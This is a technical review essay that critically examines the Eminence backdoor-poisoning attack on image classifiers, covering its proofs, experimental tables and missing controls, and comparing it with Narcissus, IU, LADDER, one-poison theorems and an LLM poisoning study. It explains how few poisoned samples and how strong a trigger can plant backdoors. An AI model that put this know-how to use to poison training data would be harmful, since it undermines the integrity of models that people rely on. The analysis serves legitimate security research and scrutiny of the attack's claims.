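Some of the gap comes from the proof's requirement that the total push reach half its expected value. If ε is negligible, the total only has to be positive, and the same inequality then gives a best case of six images. That would fit the reported range, but only if every poisoned image pushes about as hard as possible. If the average push is half the maximum, the requirement goes back up to 24.

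The calculation also covers only one rival class. On CIFAR-10 the target class has to beat nine, and allowing for a failure against any of them raises k from the original 24 to 42. The paper also summarises the failure rate as shrinking like e^(−k), which leaves out the constant c. At k = 24, that would give a failure rate of about 4 in 100 billion instead of 5%.

Feng and colleagues mention controlled experiments in which success rose almost log-linearly with the number of poisoned images. One of their two ablation studies varies the strength of the trigger, and the other varies the amount of surrogate data. Testing the exponential claim would require varying the number of poisoned images, which neither study does.

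The condition that kμ/2 must exceed ε matters more than any of this, because it depends on the size of the training set. By the paper's own limit on drift, one poisoned image moves the weights by at most ηG/(Nλ). The push μ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and k must be greater than

εNλ/(RηG)

Suppose ε is 0.02 and one poisoned image in a training set of 50,000 gives an average push of 0.01. The attacker then needs more than four images. In a training set of five million, the average push would be 0.0001 and the attacker would need more than 400. The constant c does not change, since μ and B shrink together, but the exponential guarantee only applies once k passes this threshold. So for a fixed ε, the proposition is about the poison rate, and it gives no reason to expect that five images would be enough for every dataset size.

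### How far the assumptions hold

Strong convexity does not hold for deep networks, whose training loss has many low points and many flat directions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption, which they made to keep the analysis tractable. It would be reasonable if the victim retrained only the network's last layer, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the features fixed. The proof in effect treats this case, because it multiplies the changed weights by the old features z, but the proposition is about a network whose features also change.

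The effects of the poisoned images are probably not independent either. The images share a trigger, a training run and, in the dirty-label attack, a label. Once the model has fitted three of them, it probably already predicts the label given to the fourth, so the fourth changes the model little. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the usual approximation can be inaccurate for groups of examples, because a group can change the model a lot. Their correction for this improved the estimates for linear models.

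The positive average push is easier to defend, at least for triggered images. If the trigger gathers images into a tight cluster, training on some of them should push the others the same way. But this is not true of the whole band. In the two-feature example, with cats at (4, 0) and dogs at (0, 0), suppose the attacker poisons an image at (2, 3). With equal curvature in all directions, this changes the target's lead at another point in proportion to the dot product of the two points' features. For an image at (2, −5), which is also in the band, the dot product is 2 × 2 − 3 × 5 = −11, so the poison pushes it away from the target class. An attacker only needs the push to be positive for triggered images, so this is a fault in the proposition more than in the attack.

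The proof also assumes that the target class trails by at most ε everywhere in the band. This holds only if the classifier's real boundary runs through the band, which it may not.

The paper's central idea is that images in the sparse gap between classes have unusual influence on the weights. Feng and colleagues report that one relabelled image there shifts the weights about ten times as much as an image of equal norm from inside a class. Judging by the gradient alone, the image from inside the class should have more effect. With the standard training loss, if a clean model gives a frog picture a 1% probability of being a cat, labelling it "cat" pulls on the cat score with a strength of 0.99. For an image the model splits 50 to 50, the pull is only 0.5. Any extra influence must therefore come from H⁻¹, meaning that few clean images constrain the weights in that direction. But the proof replaces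 H with its smallest curvature and every gradient with the same limit G, so it treats both images alike. The only advantage it gives images in the gap is that the target class starts closer to winning there. Sparsity enters the proof only through ν, which protects clean accuracy.

The evidence on how well influence functions work in real networks is mixed. Koh and Liang accept that the theory breaks down for non-convex models but found that the approximations could still be informative. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested networks ranging from small ones to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The estimates were fairly accurate in the shallow networks and often wrong in the very deep and wide ones. They also depended on the penalty for large weights and on the choice of test images. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and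 colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the usual ways of checking such estimates. Eminence's default victim model, ResNet-18, falls between the shallow networks and ResNet-50. I would treat influence functions as a plausible guide to which images matter in a network like that, but not as a basis for a numerical guarantee.

### Proposition 2 and prototype balance

Proposition 1 applies to images in the ambiguous band, so Feng and colleagues also need to show that the trigger puts images there. On the surrogate, they measure the radius r of the cluster of triggered images, which is the largest distance from the cluster's centre to any image in it. They also measure how far the centre lies from the midplane between two class prototypes, and assume that this distance is at most κ for every pair of classes. They call this assumption "prototype balance".

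The proof is that if the centre is within κ of the midplane and every image is within r of the centre, then every image is within κ + r of the midplane. For example, with cats at (4, 0) and dogs at (0, 0), the midplane is x = 2, so a cluster with its centre at (2.3, 1) and a radius of 0.2 lies within 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 of the midplane.

This is correct, but it would also hold for a trigger that turned every image into a cat. If the centre were at (3.9, 0), κ would have to be at least 1.9. The proposition would then put every image within 2.1 of the midplane, but the cat prototype itself is only 2 away. The result is informative about the gap between classes only when κ is small, and the proof does not establish that it is. Mixing classes in each batch may well keep the cluster neutral, but that still needs to be proved.

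The limit on the radius is also weak. Feng and colleagues derive it from the average squared distance between triggered images in a batch, so it has to allow for one image being far from all the rest. For a batch of 128 images that are typically 0.3 apart, the limit is about 2.4, which is again more than the distance from the midplane to a prototype. The real radius is probably much smaller, and they say they logged it during training to check. They also assume that the prototypes point in different directions, but never use this assumption in the proof.

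Even with a small κ and a small radius, Proposition 2 would describe only the surrogate, while Proposition 1 is about the victim's features. Neither shows that images that cluster in the surrogate's feature space will also cluster in the victim's. The two results can be combined only if the trigger transfers from the surrogate to the victim, which is an experimental question.

### An earlier attack based on kernels

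In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) searched for the most effective poisoned images for a trigger chosen in advance. A direct search would require retraining the network after every small adjustment to the images. They instead replaced the network with a neural tangent kernel, a formula that approximates what a trained network will predict on a new image given its training set. The formula has an exact solution, so they could adjust the poisoned images by gradient descent without retraining.

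The test used truck and deer images from CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the trigger. The training set had about 8,000 images, so poisoning ten gave a poison rate of about 0.12%. A comparison attack simply added the stripes to randomly chosen images and changed their labels.

| Poisoned images | Success predicted by the kernel | Success on the real network | Success with ordinary poisoned images |
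|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Ordinary poisoning needed about 300 images to reach 89.3%, so the designed images were roughly ten times as efficient. But the kernel predicted 85.2% from a single image, and the network reached only 11.0%. The kernel was fitted to the victim's own architecture and data, so it models training much more closely than the assumptions behind Proposition 1 do. It was still badly wrong for the smallest numbers of images, the cases of interest here.

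Hayase and Oh also offer a different explanation for why a few images can have so much effect. In some kernels, such as the Laplace kernel, a training example influences only its close neighbours. Ten optimised poisons gave a success rate of 11% with the Laplace kernel, even on the training data. In the neural tangent kernel, an example can have a large influence on distant points, and one poison was enough for 100%. This explanation doesn't require the poisoned images to be in a sparse gap between classes.

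They also found that the best poisoned images carried a weaker version of the trigger than the test images did. To assign different labels to two nearly identical images, a model must learn to change its output sharply in response to the small difference between them. The full-strength trigger then changes the output even more.

### What one poisoned example can do

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction in input space, creates one example of length r in that direction and gives it the target label. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to any input.

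This works because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to every training example, so the clean data has little effect on what the model learns about it. Suppose there are n clean examples, none longer than R, and the cosine of the angle between each of them and the poison is below τ. For a linear classifier, training is certain to fit the poison if

r² − nτRr > 1/C

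where C is the weight the training objective gives to errors, compared with keeping the model's weights small. The r² is the poison's own pull, and nτRr is the most that all the clean examples could pull against it.

For 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, τ has to be about 0.09 to cover all of them with high probability, which makes the required length r roughly 4,400 times the length of the longest clean image. This length also grows with n, so more clean data makes the attack harder here as well, though the attacker has to increase the poison's strength rather than the number of poisoned images. The exception is a direction in which the clean data has no component, such as a pixel that is always black. Then τ is zero, r only has to exceed 1/√C, and the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

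The attacker must know the size of the training set, a limit on the length of the examples, the architecture and the training settings, but doesn't need to see any of the training data. For neural networks, the attacker must also know how sharply the trained model's output can change near the poison. The proof for neural networks covers those without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add), with very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, so the attacker can strengthen the trigger until it affects the output more than the picture does.

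In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example was enough to make the models give the attacker's answer on all test data containing the trigger. For regression tasks, where the answer is a number, producing the attacker's exact value also required access to the model's predictions. In the CIFAR-10 task, which was to tell vehicles from animals, the poisoned image, treated as a vector, was no longer than the longest clean image, presumably because the pulls of the clean images mostly cancel out instead of all opposing the poison. But the trigger added to test images was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which would obscure the picture.

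Peinemann and colleagues write that they "explicitly do not study the undetectability or stealthiness" of the attack. Their theorem settles whether one example can ever be enough, but it only partly supports Eminence, which is supposed to work with a trigger that people overlook.

### How much stronger the trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates, for a very simple model, exactly how much stronger a trigger must be to make up for fewer poisoned images. The data consists of two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. Since π is a share of only one of the two classes, the poison rate for the whole training set is π/2.

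The model's output is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and its sign decides the class. If β is zero, this is an ordinary linear classifier, which stands for a network that keeps its initial features and only learns how to combine them. If training can adjust β, the model has one nonlinear feature, which measures how far an input lies along the direction u and squares the result.

In the linear case, training on the poisoned points tilts w by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves a test point a distance α in the direction of the tilt, so the total effect is proportional to πα². To keep the effect the same with less poison, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

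With feature learning, the squared term responds to a triggered point in proportion to α². Training also gives that term a coefficient proportional to πα², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴, and α only has to grow as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant. Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.01% requires a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning and about 3.2 times as strong with it. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to π², which is negligible at these rates.

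Their main idealisation is to point u in the best direction for detecting the trigger instead of letting training find it. When they did train u, in one setting with π at 10%, the learned direction had 64% to 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. That is reasonably close, but 10% is a lot of poison, and a model might not find the direction at all from a handful of poisoned examples.

They also write that a trigger needs less strength along a direction in which the data already varies a lot, which seems to be backwards. In their formula, the required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), v is the trigger's direction and Σ describes how the data varies. T is small when the data varies a lot along v, so such a trigger should need more strength. The formula agrees with the one-poison theorem, where the easiest directions to poison are those the data never uses.

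Seddik and Seddik tested the law on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets, including ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. However, the models behind these curves were trained on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and spreads as the images, rather than on the images themselves, so the close fit mostly confirms the algebra. In a separate comparison, a neural network that learned features needed a weaker trigger than one with frozen features at every rate tested.

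They also report that, at π = 1% and a strength of 3, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it. The theory predicts that both models are equally accurate on clean data, but on handwritten digits their accuracies were 97% and 85%, so the models must also differ in something other than the exchange rate.

The tested values of π run from 36% down to 1%. Eminence poisons 0.01% of the whole training set, which corresponds to a π of 0.02%. Applying the law to Eminence means extrapolating by another factor of 50, to a level where the training sets used to test the law would have contained about one poisoned point. The law also holds the trigger's direction fixed, whereas Eminence searches for a pattern that networks respond to strongly. A well-chosen pattern could start from a much lower strength, so the law doesn't settle whether a faint trigger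 works at 0.01%.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for a finding about language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the training text with model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned existing models. This is evidence against treating Proposition 1's dependence on N as universal. It is also a stronger result than the budget law, under which 20 times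 as much data would still require a trigger about twice as strong. But they tested only a few simple backdoors, did not check whether these survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and had no need to keep the trigger faint. Their results are only suggestive for image classifiers.

### Whether the trigger needs the poison at all

Some of the attack's success could come from the trigger pattern itself rather than from the five poisoned images. The trigger might already change the predictions of an unpoisoned model, as universal adversarial perturbations do.

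In the model used by Seddik and Seddik, a trigger can push most images into the target class without any poisoning. A clean classifier with 93% accuracy assigns about 7% of triggered images to the target class, its usual error rate, if the trigger's direction is irrelevant to telling the classes apart. If the trigger instead has a strength of 4 (in units of the data's own spread) and points largely towards the target class, with a cosine of 0.8, the same classifier assigns about 96% of triggered images to that class. Seddik and Seddik remark that this "is not a backdoor" and restrict their law to triggers that have no such effect.

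There is good reason to suspect a partial effect of this kind in Eminence. The attacker optimises the pattern on an unpoisoned surrogate model so that it overrides the content of any image. Universal patterns made without a target class still tend to send most images to a few dominant labels. If the target class were one of these, the pattern would already send many images to it before any poisoning.

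I doubt that this explains everything. The trigger is made without reference to the target class, so a dominant label would match the target only by luck, and this would have to happen across three datasets and six architectures. It seems more likely that the trigger erases the original class and the poisoned images supply the new one. A dominant label is a more plausible explanation for attacks such as Narcissus and TUAP, whose triggers are meant to resemble the target class.

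To separate the poison's effect from the trigger's, one can train the same network on clean data, show it the same triggered test images, and count how many it assigns to the target class. If an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model did so for 10% of them and the poisoned model for 99%, the poison would be responsible for nearly all of the effect. If the unpoisoned model did so for 60%, the claim about five images would need restating. Counting the triggered images that lose their correct class without reaching the target would also show how much the pattern erases by itself.

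Hayase and Oh include this control (the 5.5% in the row for zero poisoned images), and Peinemann and colleagues also run their patched test data through a clean model. Feng and colleagues give no such figure in their results tables for Eminence. They could have obtained it just by running the triggered test images through the unpoisoned models they had already trained to measure the loss of clean accuracy.

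## Poisoning experiments: success rates, costs and transfer between models

Feng and colleagues report 108 results for Eminence, one for each combination of three datasets, six victim networks, three levels of attacker knowledge and two ways of labelling the poisoned images. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose images are only 32 or 64 pixels on a side. Three of the networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13-BN) are convolutional, which means they build up features from small neighbouring patches of the image, and three (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT) are transformers, which compare patches from all over it. The attacker always alters 0.01% of the training images, which is five in each CIFAR dataset and ten in TinyImageNet.

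The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in 106 of the 108 cases. This selection includes the two exceptions and the largest accuracy losses:

| Dataset | Victim | Attacker's knowledge | Labels | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | White-box | Dirty | 99.4% | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Black-box | Clean | 99.0% | −0.9 |
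| CIFAR-10 | VGG13-BN | White-box | Clean | 94.3% | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCT | Black-box | Clean | 88.1% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | Black-box | Clean | 99.9% | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | Black-box | Clean | 87.4% | +0.6 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | White-box | Dirty | 99.7% | −7.6 |
| TinyImageNet | ViT | Black-box | Clean | 90.7% | −0.2 |

The paper's headline claim of at least 90% success closely matches its tables. Some of its other statements slightly overstate the results. For example, it reports success above 99% for all the convolutional networks, but four of those 54 results are lower, and the lowest is 94.3%.

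Knowing less about the victim had little effect on the attacker's success rate. On the transformers, the average success rate was 99.1% for the white-box attacker, 94.6% for the gray-box one and 93.3% for the black-box one. On the convolutional networks, the averages were 99.1%, 99.7% and 99.9%, so the black-box attacker did slightly better than the other two. This is less surprising given that the victim trains its own network after the attack, so even a surrogate with the same architecture ends up with different weights. Zeng and colleagues also found that matching the victim's architecture didn't always give the best result for their attack, Narcissus.

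Averaged over all 54 pairs of results, Eminence succeeded 98.3% of the time with dirty (changed) labels and 96.9% with clean (correct) ones. This small gap is surprising because clean labels usually make an attack much harder. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time with dirty labels and 2.6% with clean ones. Eminence's gap may be small because its trigger overrides the picture's own content, so the model can no longer learn the label from the object in the picture. But the gap would also be small if the trigger already sent images to the target class without any poisoning.

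### The loss of clean accuracy

Feng and colleagues say in their introduction that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5%, but their tables show a loss of more than half a percentage point in 45 of the 108 cases. The convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on TinyImageNet, with an average of 4.4. On CIFAR-100, they lost between 1.5 and 3.6 points in the black-box tests. The 7.6-point loss supposedly resulted from altering ten pictures in a training set of 100,000.

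Other attacks altered far more images but usually reduced accuracy less. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 TinyImageNet images, and the accuracy of their ResNet-18 fell from 64.8% to 64.7%. Lin and colleagues altered between about 2,000 and 8,000 of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet-1K, and average accuracy stayed within 0.05 points of the clean model's. Liu and colleagues compared nine attacks that each poisoned 5% of TinyImageNet, or 5,000 images. Only one of the nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 4.9 points, the average drop under Eminence.

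The variation in the losses also suggests that the poison isn't their main cause. On CIFAR-100 with dirty labels, ResNet-34 lost 0.1 points in the white-box test and 3.0 in the black-box test. The attacker's knowledge affects which faint pattern goes onto the five pictures, but the victim should still train the same network on the same 49,995 clean images, so the change of pattern is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly three points. The transformers lost at most 1.5 points on TinyImageNet with the same number of altered images.

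The most likely explanation is that the clean models used for comparison were trained differently from the poisoned ones, such as with more passes through the data or a different learning rate. This would shift whole blocks of results together, which is roughly the pattern in the tables. The real poison rate may also have been higher than stated, perhaps because of a mistake in the code, but 5,000 poisoned images usually reduce accuracy by less than this. The effect could also be real. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so more of its test images probably lie close to a boundary, and a small shift would change more answers. However, that doesn't explain why the transformers were mostly unaffected.

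Random variation between training runs probably makes the effect of poisoning on accuracy harder to measure. Some poisoned models were up to 1.2 points more accurate than their clean counterparts, and poisoning is unlikely to have improved them. But random variation alone should produce gains as well as losses, and all 18 convolutional results on TinyImageNet are losses.

Feng and colleagues tabulate only the differences in accuracy, so readers can't check the clean models used as baselines. If those models were trained differently, Eminence reduces accuracy less than its tables indicate. The claim of a loss under 0.5% could then be true, but these results would not be good evidence for it.

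### What the black-box attacker lacked

For the black-box tests, Feng and colleagues mention only that the surrogate and victim have different architectures, although the attacker is supposed to lack the victim's data too. That difference can't distinguish the black-box tests on transformers from the gray-box ones, because both used a trigger made on a ResNet-34 surrogate.

The remaining candidate is data. The black-box attacker's images are presumably meant to come from a different source than the victim's, but the setup doesn't name another dataset. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, so a trigger made on one might well work on the other. Success with a trigger made on X-rays or handwritten digits would be much more impressive.

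Zeng and colleagues first trained the surrogate on public data that shared no classes with the victim's data. They used TinyImageNet to attack CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 (another collection of object photographs) to attack TinyImageNet, and a different face dataset to attack PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. On CIFAR-10, skipping the final training on target-class images reduced the success rate from 97.4% to 85.9%, so the attack kept most of its effect even when the surrogate had not been trained on any of the victim's classes. The attacker still needed target-class images to make the trigger, and therefore some knowledge of the task.

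Other papers use "black-box" for attackers who know more about the data. In Liu and colleagues' attack, LADDER, the attacker tunes the surrogate on part of the victim's own training set. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, describe a black-box attacker who can alter the training set but doesn't know the model. They classify the all-target attack by Schneider and colleagues as gray-box because they say it requires precise knowledge of the victim model. This conflicts with the account by Lin and colleagues, who say they follow Schneider's setting and describe an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, parameters or training method.

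The Eminence tests do provide evidence that triggers transfer between architectures. A trigger made on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, succeeded 87.4% to 99.8% of the time against three kinds of transformer.

### The comparison at 0.01%

Feng and colleagues also ran nine earlier attacks at Eminence's poison rate. On CIFAR-10, Eminence succeeded 99.0% of the time, and Narcissus came second with 39.1%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Eminence stayed above 99.8%, while most of the others failed to reach 1%.

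Giving every attack five poisoned images is the right way to test which ones work with so few, but it is weak evidence of how well the other attacks work at the rates they were designed for. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, failed at 0.01%. This was predictable because the paper's summary table lists its minimum rate as 10%, a thousand times higher. A plot of success against poison rate for every attack would have been more informative, since it would show the rate at which each one starts to work.

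Narcissus is the only serious rival, because its designers also aimed for a very low poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues reached a 97.4% success rate with 25 poisoned images. The drop to 39.1% that Feng and colleagues report with five images is believable. But Zeng and colleagues also made the trigger three times stronger at test time, and Feng and colleagues don't mention whether they did the same. If they didn't, their figure understates the success rate Narcissus can reach.

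The comparison probably used clean labels for Eminence, because the reported 99.0% matches only one of the six ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, the black-box one with clean labels. Using clean labels would make the comparison fairer to Narcissus.

The summary table also lists the lowest poison rate at which each attack exceeds 90% success, and some of these figures look much too high. It gives 7% for BadNets, but in Zeng and colleagues' tests, dirty-label BadNets reached 88.1% success on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of only 0.05%. It also gives 7% for Blended, but in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, that attack exceeded 90% at about 0.008%, which was still 50 images because the training set was so large. Differences in trigger, dataset and training could account for some of these gaps, but the table's figures are not general minimums.

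Two of the paper's summary claims also overstate the gap between Eminence's poisoning rate and those of earlier attacks. The paper says leading methods typically need a rate of at least 1%, but six of the nine attacks in its table need less. It also describes Eminence's rate as an order of magnitude lower than the strongest earlier methods' rates, but Narcissus's listed rate of 0.05% is only five times as high as Eminence's.

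### Trigger strength and surrogate data

Feng and colleagues varied two of the attacker's choices. The first was the blend weight α, which sets how strongly the pattern shows in the picture, and they tried values from 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.05 the average success rate was modest, and they suggest that such a weak pattern is hard for the victim model to memorise. Success rose sharply and approached 100% at the higher weights, with little loss of accuracy.

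If the pattern could take any ordinary pixel value, a weight of 0.2 could change a pixel by up to 51 levels out of 255. The separate limit on the pattern's values may keep the change smaller. Narcissus allows changes of up to 16 levels in the poisoned images and 48 at test time.

The description of the setup doesn't include the weight used for the main results. Since success depends heavily on that weight, some of Eminence's lead over Narcissus could come from a stronger trigger in the training images. A fair comparison would hold trigger strength constant as well as the number of poisoned images.

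Success also depends on how many images the attacker has for making the trigger. The success rate was 89.9% to 92.5% when the attacker had 5% as many images as the victim's training set, and 99.5% to 100% with 15% to 20% as many. For CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images and 15% is 7,500. Most results in the main tables are closer to the upper range, so they presumably come from an attacker with thousands of suitable images. Everyday photographs are easy enough to collect in those numbers, but medical scans or the faces of one company's staff would be harder.

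Neither experiment shows that the trigger works because of the poisoned images, since a stronger pattern, or one made with more data, would probably also have more effect on an unpoisoned model.

### Results for other attacks

The other attacks' own papers give some idea of how unusual Eminence's results are. These figures are all for ResNet-18 or a close variant:

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
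|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminence, black-box | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 99.0–99.9% |
| Eminence, black-box | TinyImageNet | 10 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Narcissus | PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% |
| Narcissus | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| Narcissus | TinyImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% |
| IU, all classes | ImageNet-1K | about 2,000 | 0.16% | 72.0% |
| IU, all classes | ImageNet-1K | about 8,000 | 0.62% | 93.8% |
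| LADDER | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | 99.99% |

Before Eminence, Zeng and colleagues had already carried out a successful attack on PubFig by altering three of 12,454 photographs, all correctly labelled. They think faces are easier to attack because they vary less than objects, so a pattern that strongly indicates one class is easier to find. The pictures were also larger, at 224 pixels on a side, which gives the attacker more pixels to work with. In the same test, dirty-label BadNets never succeeded and dirty-label Blended succeeded 30.2% of the time.

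Eminence did better on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although TinyImageNet was the hardest of Narcissus's three datasets. The other attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried on TinyImageNet mostly failed. Dirty-label BadNets succeeded 0.4% of the time with 50 poisoned images, compared with 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with 25. Eminence's 100% with ten images is therefore the most remarkable figure in its tables. TinyImageNet is also the dataset with the unexplained accuracy losses, so this is the first result to try to reproduce.

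Narcissus triggers transferred well between architectures, but unevenly. Zeng and colleagues tested all nine surrogate-victim pairings of three convolutional networks. Triggers made on GoogLeNet succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against every victim. Triggers made on EfficientNet-B0 succeeded 100% of the time against GoogLeNet, 87.8% against EfficientNet-B0 itself and 82.1% against ResNet-18. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the surrogate classifies images, since GoogLeNet was the most accurate of the three.

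#### IU on ImageNet-1K

IU, the attack by Lin and colleagues, is the only one in the table tested on full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Its task is also harder, because it plants a separate trigger for every class. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.3% at poison rates as low as 0.16%, but the detailed results for 0.16% show only 72.0% on ResNet-18 and 79.4% on ResNet-50. Elsewhere, the paper gives 91.3% for a poison rate of 0.62%.

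Still, 72.0% is a high success rate for two poisoned images per class. When Lin and colleagues removed the links between similar classes, success at their standard trigger strength fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to link, IU's success rate was only 23.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, even though each class had eight poisoned images instead of two.

Success rates vary between classes. In one set of results, the rate was at least 95% for 643 of the 1,000 classes and below 50% for 45 of them, so an attacker interested in one particular class could get a rate well below the average.

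IU transferred poorly to a transformer. Its triggers, made on ResNet-18, succeeded against ViT 5.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 75.4% of the time at 0.62%. Eminence's triggers, also made on a convolutional surrogate, succeeded against ViT at least 87.4% of the time with far less poison. The attacks differ in too many ways for IU's result to count against Eminence, but it does show that at least one carefully designed trigger transfers poorly from convolutional networks to transformers when few images are poisoned. Nobody has tested Eminence on images of the size used in the IU experiment.

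#### LADDER at 5%

Liu and colleagues tested LADDER on five datasets. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on each and lowered accuracy by 0.23 points on average. They also made triggers on each of four architectures, including a transformer, and used them against all four. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all 16 combinations.

This is weak evidence about the trigger, because 5% of the data was poisoned. In the same paper, BadNets succeeded 98.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with an unoptimised pattern. Liu and colleagues also tried random noise so weak that it changed each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255 on average. It succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, depending on whether they added it to the broad shading or the fine detail of the picture. A network can learn almost any consistent pattern from 2,500 examples, so the victim's architecture hardly matters.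 LADDER's search is useful for other purposes, such as making a trigger that survives blurring and compression.

A faint trigger is not hard to plant if the attacker can poison enough images, and Narcissus shows that a few images can be enough if the attacker can strengthen the trigger later. A trigger that must stay faint may require more poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues made a smoother version of the Narcissus trigger to get past a detector that looks for fine-grained noise. They tested it at a poisoning rate of 0.8%, 16 times their usual rate, and it succeeded 90.3% of the time.

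### Replication and missing controls

A limited search in December 2026 found no independent replication of Eminence. Feng and colleagues have released their code, and their networks and datasets are small by current standards, so repeating the main tests should not be expensive.

Independent tests matter here because attacks often do much worse when another group runs them. Schneider and colleagues report that their all-target attack works at a poison rate of about 0.15%. When Lin and colleagues ran a version of it at 0.16%, it succeeded 0.4% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. All the available results for Eminence come from its designers.

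The most important missing control is the success rate of the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, since a universal pattern can change a model's answers without any poisoning. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but their table doesn't show which trigger they used. The figure is low enough that it could be the rate at which the model mistakes other pictures for the target class without any trigger.

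Another useful test would be to repeat the attack with each of CIFAR-10's ten classes as the target. If the trigger alone pushes most predictions towards "frog", the attack would look excellent with frogs as the target but might fail with trucks. If five poisoned images gave 99% success for all ten classes, the trigger's own bias couldn't explain the results, because one pattern can't favour every class at once. The setup doesn't include the target class used for the published results.

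Feng and colleagues also give only one figure for each combination, without a range, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs. With only five poisoned images, the results could depend heavily on which images are chosen and the order in which training reaches them. Zeng and colleagues averaged their results over three repetitions. Their faintest trigger, which changed pixels by at most two levels, succeeded 30.6% of the time, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% in different parts of their paper for what appear to be the same settings.

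Variation of that size would matter little for Eminence's results on convolutional networks, nearly all of which are far above 90%. It matters more for the transformers, where 11 of the 36 gray-box and black-box results are between 90% and 92% and two are below 90%. Another set of training runs could easily change how many reach 90%.

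## Measurements of how well the trigger is hidden

Feng and colleagues describe their poisoned images as "visually indistinguishable" from the originals. Their evidence is a figure that shows a few sample images with and without the trigger. They don't measure how much the trigger changes an image or test whether people notice it.

Sample images can make a trigger seem less visible than it is, partly because papers print them small, so Lin and colleagues added enlarged versions of theirs. Other researchers have measured similar triggers and shown them to people. Their results give a rough idea of how visible Eminence's trigger is likely to be.

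### Measuring the change to an image

Four common measures compare the triggered image with the original. The simplest is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on all the pixels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes, and converts it to decibels:

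PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, and every extra 6 dB halves the typical change. If the two images are identical, PSNR is infinite.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the images one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2mm′ + c₁)(2q + c₂) / ((m² + m′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂))

Here m and m′ are the window's average brightness before and after the change, and v and v′ are the variances of its pixel values. The covariance between the original and changed pixel values, q, is high when light and dark areas stay in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable in very dark or flat windows. The result averaged over all windows is 1 for identical images.

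LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by running them through a network trained on ordinary pictures and adding up the differences between the network's internal features for each. Its designers fitted the weights in this sum to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0.

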